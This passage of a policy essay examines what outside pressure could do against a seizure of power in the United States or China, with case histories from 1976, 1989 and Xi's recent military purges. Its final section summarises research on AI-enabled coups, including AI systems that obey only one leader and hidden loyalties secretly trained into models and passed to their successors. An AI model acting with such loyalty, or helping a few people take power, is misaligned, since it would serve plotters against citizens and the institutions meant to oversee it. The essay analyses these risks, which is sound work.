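Political scientists are divided too. Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 of them in July 2026 for *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). About 55 per cent said the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41 per cent said its elections were tilted and its checks weak. On average they rated American democracy 60 out of 100, up from 53 in April 2025.

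The Democrats then won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 258 of the 435 seats in the House (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). The political scientist Frances Lee, who had predicted a normal midterm, said afterwards that she had been too cautious (Sides, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, 2026). Turnout was the second highest for a midterm in more than a century. Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the state's districts to win 11 of its 14 seats, but Democrats looked likely to take 10. Trump had said he would accept only "honest" results, but he accepted these and congratulated the Democrats. McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, concluded that Trump's future attempts to undermine democratic institutions would fail. Bacon (2026), in *Democrats Won. Democracy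 Still Hasn’t*, countered that the party had won despite antidemocratic barriers that remain.

The result weakens the claim that American elections are badly tilted, and it gives Congress a reason to resume its oversight in January 2027. It does not refute Levitsky and colleagues, who pointed out that governments of this kind sometimes lose elections, as Poland's did in 2023. On the evidence so far, nobody has seized power in the United States. The dispute is about how far a lawfully elected president exceeded his powers, so other governments had no single event to which they could apply the anti-coup norm.

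The public record contains no sanction, suspension or refusal of recognition over American democracy since 2025. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, lowered its rating of American civic freedoms from "narrowed" to "obstructed" in December 2025 (CIVICUS Monitor's *USA downgraded in global ratings report on civic freedoms*, 2025), but the rating carries no penalty. Two French members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly moved to suspend Israel's observer status over a new death penalty law. The motion failed, and the assembly asked the United States, which is also an observer there, only to pause executions, Agence Europe reported.

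The closest thing to a penalty came from the Netherlands. In October 2025 the heads of its two intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans and were watching for political misuse of intelligence and human rights violations. The following month CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some information with the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought the American strikes on them were illegal. American officials disputed the report.

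### What outsiders could withhold

If somebody did seize power in Washington, other states would have six main ways to respond.

| Lever | Who holds it | Time to take effect | Cost to the holder | American insiders it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | EU, Canada, Mexico, Japan, China | Weeks to months | Usually larger than the American loss, relative to income | Farmers, manufacturers, retailers |
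| US government debt | Central banks and private funds | Days | Losses on the bonds they still hold | Treasury, banks, property owners |
| Payments and the dollar | Mostly Washington itself | Days for payments, decades for the dollar | Disruption of their own trade | Banks |
| Military bases | Host governments | About a year | Weaker defence | Senior officers, some members of Congress |
| Intelligence | Britain, Canada, Australia and others | Hours | Loss of American intelligence | Intelligence officials |
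| Recognition | Every state | Hours | A hostile Washington if the other side wins | Officials choosing between rival presidents |

**Trade.** By the earlier calculation, a complete break in trade would cost Europeans about one and a half times as much as Americans, relative to income. Canada's economy is about a fourteenth the size of the American one, so Canadians would lose about fourteen times as much as Americans by the same measure. Canada also sends roughly three quarters of its goods exports to the United States. Allies would do better as a group. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia had a combined GDP of about $35 trillion in 2025, against $31 trillion for the United States, so the two sides' losses would be about equal.

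Tariffs could affect influential Americans. In 2024 Canada, Mexico and the EU bought about half of America's $2.1 trillion of goods exports. In 2025 the EU drew up a retaliation list of American goods worth €93 billion, including soybeans, bourbon and aircraft, which are made in places whose politicians would hear complaints. It shelved the list after the Turnberry trade deal. EU governments can approve tariffs by a weighted majority, but sanctions require all 27 to agree. The EU's anti-coercion instrument, adopted in 2023, covers only economic coercion of the EU or its members, so a coup that left European trade alone would not trigger it.

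China could put trade pressure on the United States faster than any other country because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors and missiles. It restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, and by May Ford had halted production at a plant in Chicago. Washington soon agreed to a truce. But China was bargaining over tariffs and technology, and it has never penalised a foreign government for being undemocratic.

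**Government debt.** Foreigners held about $9.3 trillion of US Treasury bonds at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of the debt held by the public. Holders in Japan had about $1.2 trillion, in Britain $0.9 trillion and in China $0.7 trillion. Governments control only part of this, because much of the British total belongs to private funds that keep their bonds in London.

A foreign central bank can sell US Treasury bonds in a day, but the sale would push down the price of its remaining bonds and push up its own currency, which hurts its exporters. If a large sale raised American borrowing costs by half a percentage point, the Treasury, which refinances roughly $10 trillion a year, would pay an extra $50 billion in the first year, or about 0.16 per cent of GDP. Mortgages and company loans would also become more expensive, and voters and business people would notice that sooner than the Treasury's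 extra costs.

The Federal Reserve could buy the Treasuries that foreigners sold. In March 2020 foreigners sold about $300 billion of them in a panic, and the Fed bought roughly a trillion dollars' worth within weeks. After a seizure of power, the Fed's governors would have to choose whether to side with the president, as Viktor Gerashchenko did at Russia's central bank in 1993. Foreign central banks also keep well over $2.5 trillion of their Treasuries at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Washington could freeze them, as it froze Russia's reserves in 2022. A government that wanted to punish the United States by selling would have to do so before Washington froze its holdings.

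**Payments and the dollar.** SWIFT, which cut off Russian banks in 2022, is a Belgian company subject to EU law. The EU could make it cut off American banks too, but European firms would then struggle to pay for oil, aircraft and anything else priced in dollars, because dollar payments pass through American banks. The dollar is on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades, and its share of the world's disclosed reserves has fallen only slowly, from over 70 per cent in 2001 to about 57 per cent.

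Washington can cut Europeans off from payment services far more easily than Europe can do the same to Americans. In 2025 it sanctioned judges at the International Criminal Court, and one of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, said he had lost the use of payment cards and ordinary online accounts in Europe. That December it barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the United States over the EU's rules for online platforms. European officials who listed American usurpers for travel bans and asset freezes could expect the same treatment.

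Governments that host American troops can ask them to leave. In 2025 the United States had about 80,000 troops in Europe, 55,000 in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle gave American forces about a year to leave France. In 1975 Turkey took control of most American installations on its territory after Congress stopped arms sales over the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978 and the bases reopened.

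Losing the bases at Ramstein in Germany or Yokosuka in Japan would matter a great deal to the American officers whose war plans depend on them. It might not trouble a president who thinks the bases are a favour to the hosts, as Trump has often implied. Congress disagrees, and in December 2025 it passed limits on cutting the American force in Europe below 76,000 troops. Allied commanders talk to American officers every day, so they could easily warn them privately, much as the United States warned Brazil's officers in 2022. South Korea, however, could not credibly threaten to expel the American troops that protect it from North Korea.

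**Intelligence.** The United States shares intelligence most closely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a station that helps to detect missile launches, and Britain supplies a large share of the group's intercepted communications. Allies could slow the flow within hours, without a vote or announcement. But they receive more than they give, and Washington has used such dependence as leverage. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards peace talks. A cut by allies would mostly hurt career analysts and spies. They might dislike a seizure of power anyway, and usurpers need their support less than that of the army and police.

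**Recognition.** Britain's recognition of Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president in 2019 helped keep about $1.9 billion of Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England out of the hands of Nicolás Maduro, who controlled the country. The United States is much less exposed to this kind of pressure because it keeps its gold at home and its official holdings of foreign currency are under $50 billion.

Recognition could still matter in a disputed succession. If two people claimed the presidency on inauguration day, every foreign government would have to decide whose ambassador to receive and whose calls to take. Allies recognized Joe Biden's victory quickly in November 2020. Early and nearly unanimous recognition would help generals, judges and civil servants guess who would win, and allies would lose little if the claimant they backed prevailed. It might also backfire, because a president accused of taking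 power illegally could present his rival as Europe's candidate.

### Nobody to organise the others

The United States has usually organised penalties against other states, as it did against Haiti in 1993 and Russia in 2022. If a coup happened in Washington, the other democracies would have to act without the United States, and each would be tempted to leave the work to the others.

Suppose that twenty allies could each join an embargo at a cost of 1 per cent of GDP. Each one that joins raises the chance of restoring lawful government in Washington by one percentage point, and success is worth 10 per cent of GDP to every ally. If all twenty join, the chance rises by 20 points, so each ally gains an expected 2 per cent of GDP for a cost of 1 per cent. But each ally's own participation adds only one point, which is worth 0.1 per cent of GDP to it, for the same cost of 1 per cent. Every ally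 therefore does better by staying out, whatever the others do, and the embargo doesn't happen.

An organiser can change these sums by punishing states that stay out or compensating those that join. Washington has punished states that stay out by threatening to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they deal with a sanctioned country. The other democracies can't make a comparable threat, and an American government under embargo could use the dollar threat against them. It could also impose tariffs on one country and offer another an exemption. In 2025 the EU, Britain and Japan each negotiated separately with Washington over tariffs.

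Dependence on American defence makes the problem worse. The United States accounts for about three fifths of NATO's military spending, and most European members rely on its nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Many fly the F-35 fighter, which needs American parts and software updates. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the Turnberry deal by saying it was also about security and Ukraine. An ally that would accept a 15 per cent tariff to keep American protection would probably accept much more before giving up that protection over how Americans choose their president.

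European governments can act together against Washington when the threat is to one of them. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his bid to acquire Greenland from Denmark. The European Parliament froze approval of the Turnberry deal, France called for using the anti-coercion instrument, and American shares fell by 2 per cent in a day. Trump dropped the threat the next day. But the Europeans were defending an ally's territory, and Trump could back down without losing office, while usurpers who expected prison would not retreat so easily.

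Russia and China would have less reason than US allies to help resist a coup. Either might recognise a new government early in exchange for concessions on Ukraine or Taiwan. If they did impose penalties, they would give the usurpers a foreign enemy to blame.

### Whether markets would act anyway

The best reply is that investors could punish a coup without any government deciding to act. Investors around the world own American shares and bonds and can sell them within minutes, without forming a coalition or fearing tariffs. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. Shares fell by about 12 per cent in four trading days, and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose by about half a percentage point in a week. On 9 April he suspended most of the tariffs for 90 days, saying that people had been getting "a little bit yippy". Britain's prime minister Liz Truss resigned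 in October 2022, four weeks after her tax cuts had caused a sell-off in government bonds. Similarly, Chacha and Powell find that coup leaders in trading economies tend to step aside to restore confidence.

Business leaders might also turn on a usurper. After the Capitol attack, the National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby usually friendly to Republicans, urged the vice president to consider removing Trump under the constitution, and dozens of companies stopped donating to the politicians who had voted against certifying the election result. Many resumed donating within two years.

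Both examples of market pressure involved economic policies that investors expected to cost them money. Investors have reacted much less to whether a president obeys the law. On 6 January 2021, with a mob inside the Capitol, the S&P 500 share index closed higher, and it set a record the next day. It rose by about 16 per cent in 2025, when V-Dem recorded the largest one-year fall in American democracy in its data, which begin in 1789. The dollar fell by about 9 per cent against other major currencies that year, but tariffs and expected interest rate cuts explain much of the fall.

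A government can also frighten its own companies into silence. Levitsky and colleagues report that large, top-ranked law firms represented about 75 per cent of the plaintiffs challenging Trump's executive orders in his first term, but only 15 per cent in 2025, after he had threatened several such firms. Major Democratic donors also held back because they feared investigation. Russian billionaires kept quiet after 2022 for a similar reason, though they risked far more.

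Markets would probably react violently if nobody knew who could lawfully order the Treasury to pay its debts, or if two presidents gave the Fed conflicting instructions. That would put pressure on generals, bankers and members of Congress to end the dispute within days. They could end it by removing the usurper or by accepting him, and investors would probably welcome either.

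## China: seizures of power inside a closed party, and the sanctions of 1989

On the evening of 6 October 1976, four weeks after Mao Zedong's death, guards in Beijing arrested four members of the Politburo, the committee that led China's ruling Communist Party. One of them was Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. Hua Guofeng, the premier and Mao's chosen successor, had planned the arrests with a few colleagues. The government announced them about two weeks later, and no foreign government imposed a penalty.

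Anyone who seized power in Washington would break published rules on elections and terms of office, and foreign governments would know it. China's leaders gain and lose power inside a party that meets in private and bends its own rules. Other governments have penalised China once after such a struggle, in June 1989, for killing civilians.

### The arrests of October 1976

Jiang and her allies Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen had risen during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign of political persecution that Mao launched in 1966. Their opponents called them the Gang of Four. Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) reconstructs their fall from memoirs, diaries and party documents.

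Hua considered putting the matter to a vote. The Gang held two of the four seats on the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Among the thirteen Politburo members in Beijing, it had four votes and Hua had at least six. But the losers could have appealed to the Central Committee, the larger body that chose the Politburo under the party's charter. Marshal Ye Jianying and the party elder Chen Yun went through its membership several times and decided they could not be sure of winning there.

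They also knew that a majority of the Soviet leadership had tried and failed to remove Nikita Khrushchev in 1957. His defence minister flew Central Committee members to Moscow in military planes, and they kept Khrushchev in office.

So Hua's side used force. Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leadership's bodyguards, had his men seize the others as they arrived for what they thought was a meeting, while Jiang was detained at home. The army took no part in the arrests, but Ye had secured its commanders' support beforehand, and soldiers of the Beijing garrison helped take over the radio and television stations. The Central Committee had not met, and Jiang wrote to Hua from detention that she did not know whether this was its decision.

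The Gang had impressive titles but no troops. Zhang Chunqiao headed the army's political department, but Wang Hongwen called him only a "rubber stamp" there. Yao had written in his diary that February, "I have no iron in my hand, just a pen." The Gang's allies in Shanghai had an armed militia, and some of them wanted to fight, but they gave in on 13 October because they knew the militia could not resist the army. One of them, Ma Tianshui, had complained that Hua's side had carried out "a palace coup", making the arrests first and looking for evidence afterwards.

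Hua's side justified the arrests by accusing the Gang of preparing a coup. Torigian and several other historians reject the accusation. *“Smashing the Gang of Four” Revisited* uses participants' memoirs to argue that Hua's side were the usurpers. Hua was already premier and the party's first vice chairman, so the arrests look more like a self-coup than a coup.

Many political scientists treat a succession in a closed ruling party as a kind of market, in which a defined group chooses whoever offers it the best policies or rewards. Torigian thinks the rules were too weak for that. Contenders fought over which body would decide, their records in the revolution counted for more than their policies, and guards and soldiers had to judge whose orders to obey. He calls such contests a "knife fight with weird rules". Shih, reviewing Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, considers it a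 major contribution and also stresses prestige and the ability to mobilise the agencies that use force.

The rules still had some effect, because the winners wanted to look legitimate. A Central Committee meeting confirmed the purge in July 1977, nine months after the arrests.

### No election to overturn

Foreigners learned of the arrests from the Daily Telegraph, whose Beijing correspondent reported them on 12 October. The Soviet party, which had been quarrelling with the Chinese party for some fifteen years, congratulated Hua on becoming chairman, and Beijing rejected the message.

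The question of recognition did not arise, because the governments that recognised the People's Republic had accepted rule by the Communist Party, and the party still ruled. Their ambassadors dealt with the same foreign ministry, and with the same minister, Qiao Guanhua, until he lost his job in December. The United States recognised the rival government on Taiwan until 1979, so it had no recognition of the People's Republic to withdraw. It kept its liaison office in Beijing open.

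The anti-coup rules written since then would not have helped, because they protect elected governments, and no Chinese leader since 1949 has won a free national election. Other governments could in principle object when a faction breaks the party's charter, but they would need to know what had happened in the party's meetings, and they would be defending the procedures of a party whose monopoly on power many of them reject.

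Outsiders have sometimes waited a long time to learn what happened in a Chinese power struggle, and by then the winner has usually been signing agreements for months. Lin Biao, Mao's previous chosen successor, died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing China after an alleged plot. Beijing did not publicly confirm this until July 1972. In the meantime, Henry Kissinger and later President Nixon visited Beijing and negotiated with the remaining leaders.

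### Zhao Ziyang and the killings of June 1989

In April 1989 students began gathering in Beijing's Tiananmen Square to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist former party leader, and to demand press freedom and action against corruption. Zhao Ziyang held the party's top post, general secretary, and wanted to calm them with concessions. Deng Xiaoping, who was 84 and held real power, wanted martial law. Deng's only remaining office was the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

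On 17 May Deng settled the matter at a meeting in his house. Zhao refused to carry out the decision and soon lost all influence. In *Prisoner of the State*, a memoir he recorded in secret, he wrote that the leaders had not formally voted and that the party's charter gave him alone the right to convene the Standing Committee. Deng's defenders could point to a secret 1987 party decision to refer the most important questions to Deng.

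China's parliament, the National People's Congress, had the legal power to overturn martial law, and some of its members collected signatures for an emergency session. Its chairman, Wan Li, was abroad and met President George H. W. Bush in Washington on 23 May. He flew home early but stopped in Shanghai, where he endorsed martial law on 27 May.

On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into the centre of Beijing. The government put the dead at about 200 to 300, including soldiers, while other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand. Major General Xu Qinxian of the 38th Army had refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators and went to prison for it, but other officers took his place. The Central Committee formally dismissed Zhao on 24 June, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

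Researchers do not usually count these events as a coup. Powell and Thyne's definition requires an attempt to unseat the sitting executive. President Yang Shangkun and Premier Li Peng both kept their posts, and Deng, who gave the orders, had been the real leader for a decade. He arguably carried out a self-coup against the party's own procedures, but he did not close an elected parliament, and the party body entitled to dismiss Zhao did so, though only afterwards.

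Foreign governments imposed sanctions in response to the shootings and the arrests that followed. They did not take up Zhao's case or make his return a condition for lifting the sanctions.

### The sanctions and how long they lasted

On 5 June 1989 Bush suspended American arms sales to China and visits between the two countries' military leaders. On 20 June he suspended other high-level contacts and asked the World Bank to postpone new loans. The European Community agreed on similar measures at its summit in Madrid a week later, and Japan held back a large package of cheap loans. Congress wrote several of the American measures into law in early 1990 and allowed the president to waive them.

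| Measure of June 1989 | What happened next | In force now |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on arms sales | Waivers for some satellite exports | Yes |
| American ban on high-level contacts | Bush broke it in secret within two weeks | No |
| Freeze on about $780 million of new World Bank loans | Some lending resumed in early 1990 | No |
| Freeze on Japanese loans of ¥810 billion | Lending resumed in November 1990 | No |
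| European arms embargo | France and Germany tried to end it in 2004–05 | Yes |
| Other European measures | Most ended in October 1990 | No |

Bush had headed the American liaison office in Beijing in the 1970s and knew Deng personally. On 1 July, eleven days after he announced the ban on high-level contacts, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, landed in Beijing on an unmarked military plane. Deng told him that the United States had caused the trouble between the two countries and should end it. Scowcroft returned publicly in December, and reporters then uncovered the July trip.

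Bush never used the largest penalty available, which was to end China's normal tariff status. China paid the same low tariffs as most other countries only because the president renewed that status every year. Ending it would have raised duties on many Chinese goods several times over. Bush renewed it in May 1990 and vetoed two bills in 1992 that would have attached conditions to it. American importers, aircraft makers and wheat farmers wanted the trade, and Hong Kong, then a British colony, handled much of it.

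China's veto in the Security Council gave it something else to bargain with. In November 1990 Bush needed the Council to authorise war against Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait. China abstained on 29 November instead of vetoing the resolution, and the next day Bush received its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, at the White House. Japan's prime minister visited Beijing in August 1991, and Britain's came a few weeks later. In fiscal year 1993 China borrowed about $3 billion from the World Bank, more than any other country.

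Bill Clinton had accused Bush of coddling dictators, and in May 1993 he made the next renewal of China's trade status depend on progress on human rights. The Chinese government defied him, detaining several dissidents around the time that Secretary of State Warren Christopher came to Beijing in March 1994 to discuss human rights. On 26 May Clinton renewed the status anyway and ended the link between trade and human rights. His one new penalty was a ban on imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. By then Americans were buying nearly $40 billion of Chinese goods a year, about three times as much as in 1989.

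The pressure had won a few concessions that were easy for the leadership to make. Beijing lifted martial law in January 1990 and released 211 detainees in May, two weeks before Bush's decision on tariffs. In June it let the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi leave the American embassy, where he had sheltered for a year, and the G-7 relaxed its position on loans the following month. China's economic growth fell to about 4 per cent in 1989 and 1990, but the government had been squeezing credit since 1988 to control inflation, so sanctions explain only part of the slump. Growth reached 14 per cent in 1992.

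The 1989 sanctions still in force are mostly military. The United States still bans exports of arms and police equipment to China, and it withholds some government insurance for investors there. The European arms embargo is a single line in a summit declaration, and each member state decides what it covers. It has probably lasted because lifting it would anger Washington, while keeping it deprives European companies of only one customer.

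The arms ban also removed a possible constraint on future coups. In the 1980s American companies sold China helicopters and had begun to modernise its fighter aircraft. After the ban, China turned to Russian suppliers and later to its own. Brazil's officers did not want to lose American training and equipment in 2022, but China's officers have had neither since 1989.

### The generals, 2023 to 2026

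Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has removed most of the military high command in three years. According to China Leadership Monitor, the purge began in July 2023, when the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, lost their posts. In October 2025 a defence ministry spokesman announced that the party and the army had expelled nine senior officers, according to Xinhua's *China expels 9 senior officials, former officials from CPC, military* (2025). They included He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission.

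On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang, a veteran of the 1979 war with Vietnam, was the son of a general who had served alongside Xi's father. In August the two men lost their seats on the state's version of the commission, which has the same membership as the party's. That left two of the seven members active, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The official findings, published on 21 September in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accuse them of forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes for promotions. Military prosecutors now have their cases.

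The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October. It had 205 full members when a party congress elected it in 2022, and 162 attended, according to the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Caixin counted 33 members and alternates among those expelled, and Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) puts the number of military figures at 16. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, joined the Politburo. He also holds a post overseeing discipline in the armed forces. In November a team of lecturers toured the armed forces to explain the party's decisions and spoke directly to more than 101,000 people.

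The numbers are less certain below the commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who have gone missing from important meetings or may have been purged. Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, compares that total of 101 with about 176 top posts. The share of posts now empty may be lower than the 57 per cent this implies, since several officers may have held the same post in turn and others have replaced them. Some of the 65 may also be ill or retired.

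Nobody outside the leadership knows why Xi turned on Zhang Youxia. Some Western analysts suggested that he had been plotting a coup, and The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that he had passed nuclear secrets to the United States. The Irish Times' *China has purged its highest ranked general* (2026) pointed out that both stories are almost impossible to check because people at the top of the Chinese system do not brief reporters. Two days after the announcement, IntelliNews' *Questions mount as China scrambles to quash coup rumours* (2026) contrasted social media rumours of an attempted coup with news agency reports that pointed to a purge. *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power*, from the Indian research institute IDSA, quotes analysts who call the arrests themselves a "coup or counter-coup" by Xi's faction.

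*Making sense of Zhang Youxia's downfall* (Jerdén, Johansson and Ledberg, 2026) counts the explanations given in 42 expert analyses. Twenty-nine described a power struggle, ten accepted corruption as a reason and seven pointed to disagreements over policy, chiefly over how soon the army should be ready to attack Taiwan. The idea that Zhang had led a coup or mutiny got little support. The experts split twenty to twenty on whether the purge showed Xi's strength or his weakness. These are counts of opinions, most of them based on only the same few official statements. The analyst Bill Bishop answered "we don't know" nearly twenty times in one podcast about the purge, according to European Values' *'We Don't Know'*.

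On the public evidence, this was a purge by a leader using powers the party gives him. As in 1976, the Central Committee approved the removals nine months after they began. If Xi had acted to stop a real plot, or had invented one to remove a rival, the announcements would probably have been much the same, and no foreign government could have told the difference in time to respond.

### What outsiders could withhold

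Even if outsiders learned of an illegal seizure of power in Beijing and agreed to punish it, they would have little leverage. China meets all three of Levitsky and Way's conditions for this, as it already did in 1989, and by the size formula the outsiders' position is now much weaker. In 1989 the American economy was about sixteen times as large as China's, so a complete break in trade would have hurt China roughly sixteen times as much as the United States, relative to income. With GDPs of about $31 trillion and $19.6 trillion in 2025, the ratio is now 1.6. It is barely above one for the European Union, and about 3.4 for the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia combined.

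| Lever | Size in 2025 | Who holds it | What China could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export markets | $3.8 trillion of goods, about a fifth of GDP | EU ($560 billion), United States ($420 billion), others | South-East Asia, Africa, spending at home |
| Crude oil | 11.6 million barrels a day, over 70% of use | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others | Stocks of over a billion barrels, coal, electric cars |
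| Soybeans | 112 million tonnes, over 80% of use | Brazil (about three quarters), United States | Stocks, other feed, less meat |
| Access to dollars | About $3.4 trillion in foreign reserves | Mainly the United States | Payments in yuan, already about half of its own cross-border total |

The United States tested the first of these levers in 2025, for other reasons. Its tariffs on Chinese goods briefly reached 145 per cent, and Chinese exports to America fell by a fifth over the year. China's total exports still grew by more than 5 per cent, because it sold more to South-East Asia, Europe and Africa. A joint embargo by the United States and the EU would be far more serious. It would cut off sales worth about 5 per cent of China's GDP, and factory owners and coastal provinces would feel it within weeks. But the United States and the EU would run short of batteries, electronics, ingredients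 for medicines and the refined rare earths that China has already withheld once.

An oil embargo on China would be hard to impose, even though most of its oil arrives by sea. Russia, which supplies about a fifth of China's oil imports, partly by pipeline, would not want to join, and the Gulf states would lose their largest customer. Stopping the tankers by force would be an act of war against a nuclear power. China's stocks could also replace all its oil imports for about three months, longer than most coups take to succeed or fail.

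China's food imports are mostly feed for pigs and poultry. It grows nearly all its own rice and wheat, so an embargo would make meat more expensive without causing hunger. Brazil would have to take part, and it earns more than $30 billion a year, over 1 per cent of its GDP, from selling soybeans to China. American farmers lost that market for several months in 2025, when Chinese buyers stopped ordering their soybeans, and in December Washington announced $12 billion in aid for farmers.

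Cutting Chinese banks off from the dollar would do the most damage to both sides in the shortest time. China's four largest banks are the biggest in the world. In 2023 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, estimated that sanctions on the country's main banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk, close to Britain's annual output, without counting China's reserves. Governments might accept such a loss if China attacked Taiwan, but probably not over a change in the party's leadership. Western controls on exports of advanced chips are narrower, and they were already in place before any coup.

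Financial sanctions on individuals are much cheaper, and they can reach Chinese officials. After Washington sanctioned Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, in 2020, she said she kept piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her. But she lived in an international financial centre. Since 2014 the party has kept officials whose spouses and children live abroad out of many senior posts, partly to stop them from moving money out of the country. The generals and security chiefs who would decide a power struggle in Beijing therefore have less to lose overseas than Guatemala's exporters had in 1993.

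### Whom outsiders would prefer

Outside governments have preferences among Chinese leaders but rarely state them. Taiwan, Japan and the United States would presumably favour whoever is least inclined to invade Taiwan. Russia would favour a leader who keeps buying its oil and selling it industrial goods during its war in Ukraine. Exporters such as Brazil and Saudi Arabia mainly want China to keep buying their goods. Because these interests differ so much, the same faction could face an embargo from some countries and receive new contracts from others.

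They would also struggle to know which side to favour. According to some of the analyses that Jerdén and colleagues collected, Zhang Youxia thought the army would not be ready for Taiwan until about 2035, while Xi wanted it ready by 2027. On that reading, Taipei and Washington lost a moderating influence when Zhang was removed in January. Yet according to 22 of the analyses, his removal made an attack less likely in the short term because it disrupted the chain of command, and according to 11, it raised the danger later. Torigian argues that the successions after Stalin and Mao were more a settling of scores than a victory of reformers over conservatives, so a faction's supposed programme is a poor guide to why it fights or what it will do.

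Open foreign support could ruin a Chinese faction. The leadership blamed foreign forces for the protests of 1989, and the story about nuclear secrets would have been a deadly accusation against Zhang Youxia whether or not it was true. American officials had reason to value Zhang and Liu. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had met Zhang in Beijing in August 2024, and Liu had spoken by video with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, through the channel General Milley used in January 2021. Xi spoke by telephone with both Putin and Trump on 4 February 2026, eleven days after he removed Zhang and Liu. The Chinese account of the call with Trump focused on Taiwan and American arms sales to the island.

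## How frontier AI changes outside pressure on a seizure of power

Foreign penalties for a coup are meant to influence people who could refuse to take part. Hua Guofeng needed Wang Dongxing's guards to arrest the Gang of Four in 1976, and Boris Yeltsin could not clear his parliament in 1993 until Pavel Grachev agreed to use tanks. Frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time and the computing power needed to build and run them) might let a future usurper do without many such people. Most frontier AI is in the United States and China, where outsiders already have little leverage.

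### Where the models and the chips are

The strongest publicly available models in late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) ranks OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the leading American models on 3 December. The American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap may be wider.

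The gap in computing power is much larger. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

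All other countries share the rest, which is less than a fifth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2031 and China about 15 per cent.

### How AI could help a small group take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could change coups. They note that even dictators rely on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going. If machines could do all this work, a ruler would need far fewer people's consent.

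Frontier AI could help someone seize power in three ways. First, a head of state, general or company chief could openly deploy AI systems that obey only him. A president who commands the armed forces could plausibly insist that military AI follow his orders, and in a crisis the designers might never settle what it should do when those orders break the law. Second, people who control an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to them, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build. Third, a few people with exclusive access to much better AI for planning, persuasion or hacking could outmanoeuvre the institutions that are supposed to check them.

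Davidson and his co-authors think an AI-enabled coup could happen in an established democracy. They point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. They argue that a coup in the leading AI country could eventually give the plotters power over the rest of the world. That would give foreign governments a much bigger stake in the outcome than they had in Moscow in 1993.

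Their argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields, which did not exist in April 2025. The open or hidden loyalty of such systems matters only if governments and armies come to depend on them. Models have improved greatly since then, but people still make up the armies and police forces of both countries, so a president who ordered an illegal arrest would need officers to carry it out.

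Competition between AI companies is another obstacle to a seizure of power. A plotter with one company's best model would face opponents using rival models nearly as good. The top American companies are still close together, and a downloadable Chinese model is only months behind. But Forethought expects fewer companies to stay at the frontier as costs rise, and warns that a government might merge them into one project for security reasons. A single national project would remove much of the protection that competition provides, and the president would probably control it.

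Hidden loyalty is the most speculative part. According to the report, building one into a prominent AI system without anybody noticing would have been very difficult in 2025. Plotters would also have to trust that the system was loyal to them, because an AI that behaved unpredictably during a coup could be as dangerous to them as a general who changed sides.

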